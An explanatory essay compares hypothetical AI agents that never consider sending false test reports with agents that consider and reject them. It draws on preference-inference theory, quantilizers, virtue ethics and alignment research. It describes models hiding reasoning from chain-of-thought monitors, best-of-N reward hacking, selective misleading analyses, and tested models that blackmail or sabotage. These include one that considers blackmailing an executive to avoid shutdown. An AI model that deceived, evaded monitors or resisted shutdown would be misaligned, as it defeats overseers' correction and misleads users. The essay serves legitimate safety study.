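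Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large set of options. That is poor advice for someone reading Agent A's traces, because a reader who assumes that A considered everything will conclude that it rejected the false report. In their own results, assuming too many options helped slightly, on average, when the person had considered her best option, but hurt when she had overlooked it. A's case is like the second, because A overlooks the option it would rank highest. Their other suggestion, to check the set of options with the person, is better suited to A, although models' accounts of why they left something out have proved unreliable.

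### A goal or a way of planning

Could a reader solve the problem by observing the agent in every possible situation? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even this would not be enough. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior π, so that

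p(R) = π

Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. An agent that always reports honestly may value honesty and plan well, value deception and plan so badly that it always does what it likes least, or value nothing and follow a fixed routine. Agent A is a more plausible bad planner, since it values deception but seldom thinks of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle such ties. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so a love of deception with reversed planning is about as simple an explanation as a love of honesty with good planning. The explanation with no values at all is among the simplest.

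They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as sensible planning, and that observation alone can't supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. Manzini and Mariotti get around the impossibility result by assuming that an agent always takes the best of the options it considers. The test with the manager's question also needs an assumption, because an agent that dislikes false reports may still send one to please the manager.

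Looking inside an agent may help show what its goals are. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he holds them. Alice calls. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. Her call fits both goals, but we could tell which she has by looking at how she decided. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his confidence and calls if it is below half. This works only if the parts of her procedure mean what their labels suggest. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations that seems to stand for "false report" faces the same difficulty.

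If researchers assume that an agent tends to pick the best option it considers, several kinds of data would narrow down its goals. They could vary which options are available, suggest the missing one in different ways, or look in the activations for signs of what the agent considered. They could also interrupt the agent and make it choose. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention models in which economists know what a person would choose if she had to stop searching at any given moment, and Okcu and colleagues got similar data from forced choices by their agent in the maze. Agent A would choose the honest report at each interruption until the false one came to mind and then switch, while Agent B would never switch.

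### When stored values stop fitting

One could object that A's filter is part of its values. A shopkeeper who never thinks of cheating her customers seems honest, and it would be strange to say that she prefers cheating because she might decide to do it after 300 rounds of thought. On this view, an agent's tendency to leave out certain options is part of its values, and calling only the ranking its "goal" is arbitrary.

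Manzini and Mariotti touch on this in a second interpretation of their rule. A diner may fail to order a dish because he overlooked it or because he isn't "in the mood" for it, and his orders will look the same either way. But if the waiter brings that dish by mistake, and the diner ranks it above the one he ordered, he will be pleased if he had overlooked it and annoyed if he wasn't in the mood. Researchers could run a similar test on an agent by having another program change its report to say, falsely, that all the tests passed, and letting the agent see the change before the report goes out. If the agent corrects the report, the filter seems to reflect something it cares about, but if it lets the change stand, it had probably not thought of lying.

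A developer might object that an agent which never produces harmful plans is safe, whatever it would prefer. This may be true for a narrow job with predictable prompts, where measuring how often the agent misbehaves may matter more than learning its goals.

Both objections depend on the filter continuing to work when circumstances change. If it relies on something like cached values, it responds to how kinds of action have generally turned out, and a new kind of action may have no history of bad results. Suppose the shop asks the agent to find out whether an advertising campaign raised sales. The agent could analyze the figures in twenty ways and report only the one in which the campaign worked. This would mislead the shop as badly as the false test report, but it may not resemble anything that training discouraged, so A may consider it as readily as any other option. Since A prefers whatever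 gets its work accepted, it sends the misleading analysis. B works out what the shop would believe after reading the analysis and decides not to send it.

If A's filter were a commitment to honesty, we would expect it to cover the sales figures too, and researchers could test whether it does. In a human parallel, people looking for the worst possible dinner kept thinking of foods they liked, because their stored values didn't adjust to the task. B might also fail the test, since training shaped its ranking too, and that ranking may fit the old job better than the new one. But B at least responds to its current circumstances.

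The developer's "never" is also fragile because others can suggest options to an agent. If a colleague, a web page or another agent suggests a false report in 2% of A's tasks, independently of whether A thinks of it, A's rate of lying rises from 1% to about 3%, while B's stays at zero.

### What written reasoning still shows

Traces expose a good deal of bad reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes) recommends monitoring them for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that in practical settings, monitors that read traces do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer traces usually reveal more.

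A longer search makes Agent A more likely to think of lying, but if it writes the idea down, a monitor has a chance to stop the report. In the example, A writes down every option it generates, so a careful monitor could catch nearly all of its false reports. An explicit plan to lie is strong evidence that an agent is about to lie, but finding no such plan is much weaker evidence of what it would do if the idea came up.

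Two reports from late 2026 suggest that even the first use of traces is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they get more intelligent. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had found that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and had called this good news.

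The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reaches a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its tests of models before release indicate that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which, without writing out steps, solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this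 in ordinary use.

Choosing between an honest report and a false one is much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so models could probably compare the two silently even before these changes. The newer abilities matter more for plans with many steps, which a model once had to write out and may now be able to work through without writing anything down.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors and rewarded them for traces that were informative about their own outputs. Monitorability improved in all three. But the reward covers only the output a model actually produces. In the 99% of tasks where Agent A never thinks of lying, its trace could predict the honest report perfectly and earn the full reward without showing a reader that A would have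 preferred the false report if it had thought of it.

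## Whether it is better for a bad option never to arise

Agent A's honest record hides a bad ranking, but an agent with a good ranking could also fail to think of lying, and for that agent the filter is a second safeguard. Suppose that Agent C, like Agent B, would rather send nothing than a false report, but thinks of the false report in only 1% of its tasks. Suppose also that each agent mistakenly chooses the false report once in every 1,000 times that it considers it. B considers it in every task, so it sends a false report about once in 1,000 tasks, while C sends one about once in 100,000.

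Some moral philosophers go further and think a person who resembles C is better than one who resembles B, even if the two never act differently.

### What a good person leaves out of account

Aristotle distinguished virtue from continence, or self-control. A continent person does the right thing despite wanting to do something else, while a virtuous person does it wholeheartedly. The philosopher John McDowell explained the difference by saying that virtue "silences" some considerations. *Virtuous Construal*, a defence of his view, gives the example of a host who could take another piece of chocolate cake only by depriving her guests of a fair share. On McDowell's view, the cake's deliciousness is no reason for her to eat it in this situation. On the rival "overriding" view, it is still a reason, but fairness outweighs it, perhaps without any effort on her part.

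He starts from the idea that virtue is a way of seeing. A kind person sees what kindness requires, and seeing it is enough to move her, without a separate desire to be kind. If the continent person saw his situation exactly as the virtuous person does, he should be moved in the same way. But he still feels drawn to the cake, so he must see the situation differently.

The best-known objection is that doing right can involve a real loss. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that a wise person recognizes this loss. Someone who risks her life for a stranger knows what she may lose, and it would be odd to call her less virtuous for minding. Liberti (2022), in *Virtue and Continence*, describes the worry that silencing would leave the virtuous person with no attachment to what she gives up. But if she feels the loss, she is harder to distinguish from someone with good self-control. Some critics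 of McDowell reply that she still feels no conflict about what to do. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* considers this reply at most half right. *The continence of virtue* gives up the sharp distinction and treats virtue as self-control that has matured through practice and habit.

McDowell's claim is about what counts in favor of an action, so silencing is compatible with the bad option coming to mind. The host may notice the last slice and know that she could take it. An agent that always thought of the false report but saw nothing in its favor would fit his description as well as C does.

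Bernard Williams came closer to describing C. In his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, he wrote of a man who finds certain actions unthinkable, and suggested that this might show in their never occurring to him. The man would find it dishonorable even to treat them as alternatives. Williams later imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons both that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Williams's point is that a loving husband doesn't first check whether morality permits him to save her.

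Peter Railton and others have replied that morality can govern what the husband does without entering his thoughts during the rescue, as long as he is capable of thinking about it and would act differently if love were leading him to do something wrong. The example also gives C only limited support, because the husband fails to think of a justification for a good action, rather than failing to think of a bad action.

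To illustrate limits on what people can will, Harry Frankfurt described a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't go through with it. Unlike an addict, she doesn't regard the limit as an alien force, because it comes from what she cares about. Frankfurt argued that someone without any such limits would have no settled character from which to choose. Susan Wolf objected that his account doesn't require people to care about things that are worth caring about. A bigot may be unable to bring himself to help a stranger of another race. The mother's case also isn't evidence that it is valuable to filter which options come to mind, because her limit takes effect only after she has considered adoption and decided on it.

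### How people judge someone who was never tempted

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person deserves extra credit for resisting temptation, and psychologists have asked ordinary people the same question. Starmans and Bloom (2016) described two children who had promised to clean up their toys. Both cleaned up, but only one had wanted to play outside with her friends instead. Adults tended to say that the tempted child was "more good", while young children favored the untempted one.

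McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Most people do not "value the struggle"*, found the opposite in adults. In their opening example, Gabriella and Katy each find a wallet full of cash and return it, but only Gabriella wants to steal the money. The researchers asked people to invent stories in which resisting an immoral temptation would seem *more* virtuous than never feeling it, and based ten test stories on their answers. When 350 other people judged these stories, 72% of those who had to pick one person still preferred the untempted one, as did 75% of those who used a nine-point scale. No story produced a majority for the tempted person. In a second study, with 225 people and 20 stories, 78% preferred the untempted person when giving in would have harmed strangers, and 81% when it would have harmed friends or siblings. The preference was mild, averaging about one point from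 the middle of the scale.

In *Temptation and Virtue*, a 2025 working paper, Mazzuchi and colleagues tried to explain the conflict. They suspected that the children's temptations had not been immoral in themselves, since playing outside is wrong only because it breaks the promise. Berman and Small had reported in 2018 that people admire willpower when the temptation is harmless in itself, but purity when it is immoral. The table shows how many participants gave each person the higher average rating, and the rest rated them equally.

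| Participants | Tempting action | Untempted person rated higher | Tempted person rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | Immoral | 49% | 29% |
| 93 | Harmless, with children in the stories | 8% | 80% |
| 93 (same people) | Harmless, with adults in the stories | 5% | 75% |
| 328 | Harmless, and the untempted person dislikes it | 18% | 63% |
| 328 (same people) | Harmless, with nothing said about disliking it | 20% | 53% |
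| 310 | Immoral | 52% | 21% |
| 310 (same people) | Harmless | 22% | 41% |

The age of the people in the stories made little difference. It mattered more whether the untempted person disliked the activity, as the untempted child in the original study did. Someone who hates football gets little credit for working during the match. But even without that detail, participants favored the tempted person when the temptation was harmless.

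In the last study, the preference for the tempted person appeared only among participants who read all the harmless stories first. The others gave both people about equal praise for resisting harmless temptations. The preference for the untempted person in immoral cases appeared regardless of the order of the stories. Actions affected moral ratings far more than inner conflict did. In the first study, choosing the bad action lowered a person's moral rating by almost three points out of seven, while conflict about a good action lowered it by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

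None of these studies isolates the effect of thinking of a bad option. Gabriella *wants* the money, and the story leaves out whether stealing crossed Katy's mind. McManus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro that comes closer. People thought worse of someone who returned a wallet after deliberating than of someone who returned it quickly, apparently because deliberation suggested that he might have kept it. That inference may be reasonable about people, but it could mislead someone reading the traces of Agent B, which thinks of the false report every time without being drawn to it.

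### Looking for the plan with the highest rating

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about the design of AI systems. He held that an agent's values should shape which plans it generates, and that developers should not build an agent that searches for the plan some rater would score highest. Any rater, whether a person, another model or a part of the agent, will overrate some plans.

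Suppose the rater mistakenly gives top marks to one plan in 1,000. An agent that considers five plans has a 0.5% chance of coming across such a plan. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and almost 100% with 10,000. Because the agent picks the plan with the highest rating, searching more widely makes it more likely to choose a plan that only looks good.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her *judgment* that he works hard, or about working hard itself. A boy who cares about her judgment benefits from any plan that deceives her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. A boy who cares about the work may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that fool his mother or himself, and looking for them would take time away from studying.

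Research on language models supports Turner's concern about wide searches. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers and a program picks the one a reward model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, the true quality of the chosen answer rises and then falls, and that this is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that are accurate only for typical answers.

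But selection can also help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots. Without selection, the models completed 43.8% of attempts safely. Choosing among 75 candidate actions raised this by about eight or nine percentage points at several settings, but choosing almost at random lost most of the gain. Spreading the choice over several highly rated candidates helped only modestly against reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. These experiments tested ways of choosing among candidates, not Turner's alternative of an agent whose values keep the deceptive candidates from coming up.

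Other alignment researchers replied that Turner's alternative moves the problem to an earlier stage. Developers who want an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. The agent could then learn to value the pictures and generate excellent plans for making them, without having to fool anyone. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect to work well, just as a person can love his mother without a flawless idea of love. Neither side has settled by experiment how wrong the values can be before the results are bad.

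### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the harm from a search even when the rater makes mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized it in *New paper* (2015). Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them at random. At q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it acts more like an agent that always takes the highest-rated action.

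Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives the other actions a probability of zero. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

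Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 10,000 reports by careful programmers, ten of which are false, and each false report costs the shop $10,000. In the worst case, the rater scores the ten false reports highest.

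| q | Reports kept | False reports among them | Chance of sending a false report | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10% | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 100% | $10,000 |

The expected harm reaches the limit in every row, so nobody could prove a tighter limit without further assumptions. Taylor also shows that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected rating. A method that gave some action a probability above p(a)/q would break the guarantee whenever all the harm came from that action.

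The guarantee weakens when choices combine. If a harm arises only from one particular pair of decisions, quantilizing each decision separately at q = 0.1 can make that pair 100 times as likely, rather than 10 times. *When to use quantilization* adds that the proof ignores unforeseen benefits. If ordinary actions sometimes do great unforeseen good and sometimes great unforeseen harm, the two may balance in the trusted distribution. But the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and lose the beneficial ones, and in that case only plain imitation offers any guarantee.

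Like Agent C, a quantilizer is safe mainly because bad actions are rare among those it considers. But a quantilizer's designers choose the trusted distribution and can examine it, whereas C's filter comes from training and nobody can read it directly.

### What a filter could cost

An agent that doesn't think of misconduct may fail to expect it from others. Suppose the shop asks C to check reports by other agents. To catch a false claim that all 200 tests passed, C has to consider that the other agent might have lied. People may have separate systems for thinking about their own actions and those of others, but nobody has shown that models do. Researchers could train a model until it rarely proposed false reports, then measure whether it had become worse at detecting them. If it hadn't, this objection would be much weaker.

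An agent may also fail to recognize misconduct in its own plan. If C analyzes the shop's advertising figures selectively, each step can seem ordinary, so to notice the problem C would have to ask whether the result misleads the shop. If its filter keeps the idea of misleading a customer from coming to mind, C could mislead the shop without choosing to. People can search for bad options first when a task rewards it, as in the puzzle with the hidden "snake", and an agent like C might need the same ability to check its own work.

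The other disadvantage is that nobody can inspect C's restraint. When B writes that it won't send a false report because the shop would rely on it, a reader can ask whether the same reason would apply to the advertising figures, though that may not be B's real reason. But C's traces look like those of A, which would lie if it thought of lying.

How much this matters depends on how likely it is that an agent with clean traces is really A. Over 100,000 tasks, A sends about 1,000 false reports, B about 100 and C about one. If the chance that the agent is A is s, and it is otherwise C, the expected number of false reports is

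1,000 × s + 1 × (1 − s)

This exceeds B's 100 once s is above about 10%. If only the number of false reports matters and nobody suggests that the agent lie, a developer should therefore prefer A, which seldom thinks of lying, when at least 90% sure of the ranking, and B otherwise. Suggestions to lie would lower the 10% threshold, because A nearly always accepts them.

### When trained restraint carried over

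Developers can train a model on examples that avoid a bad option without discussing it, or on examples that discuss the option and reject it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared something close to these two approaches, testing versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The original model took the bad action in 22% of cases on average.

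The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI refused to do something similar, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI was more likely to reason about its ethics and values, "rather than simply ignoring the possibility" of misbehaving. Training on the best version of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

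This is evidence against teaching restraint only through examples that don't mention the bad option. But the contrast wasn't complete, because one published example of an ordinary refusal mentions the suggested sabotage, though with less discussion of the ethics. The reasoned responses may also have been better in other ways.

Both sets of training examples closely resembled the tests, and this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

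Training on material less similar to the tests carried over better. In one dataset, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This dataset had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of test-like scenarios, but training on it reduced misbehavior on the tests by as much and led to better results in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

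In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories often described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and most were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the gains from training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

After training on the advice, one model still considered blackmail. Its published reasoning lists five options, the first of which is to use an executive's affair to stop him from shutting the model down. The model rejects this option as manipulative and decides to comply with the shutdown. In that example, the training produced something like B, an agent that sees the bad option and turns it down. But the emails in the scenario had already revealed the affair, so the example shows little about which options the model would generate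 unprompted. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often blackmail appeared in the reasoning before and after training. Those rates would show whether the advice changed the options the model generated or only how it ranked them.

They also caution that their tests cover a limited range of scenarios, that most of their experiments used smaller models, and that these methods would not necessarily prevent reward hacking. The results show that teaching reasons can produce restraint that works in unfamiliar situations, but they leave open whether a filter on option generation could do the same.

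### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute about AI design is factual. Experiments could show whether a filter keeps working when the task changes, whether it makes an agent worse at detecting lies, and how quickly a wider search finds plans that fool a given rater. People's suspicion of someone who deliberates about keeping a wallet is also partly testable, since researchers could check whether such people steal more often.

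Other disagreements would remain even if B and C behaved identically in every situation. Baxley and McDowell could agree on everything the host does and still disagree about whether she has a reason to eat the cake. Someone who admires effort and someone who admires purity could agree that Gabriella and Katy will both return every wallet they find, and still rank them differently.

The developer's choice involves both kinds of question. The chance that a quiet agent is really A is a factual question, though nobody can yet measure it well. But the 10% threshold depends on the assumption that every false report is equally bad. A developer who minds a lie more when the agent prefers lying than when it slips would want better evidence before choosing the quiet agent. Measuring how often each agent lies could not show that this is a mistake.
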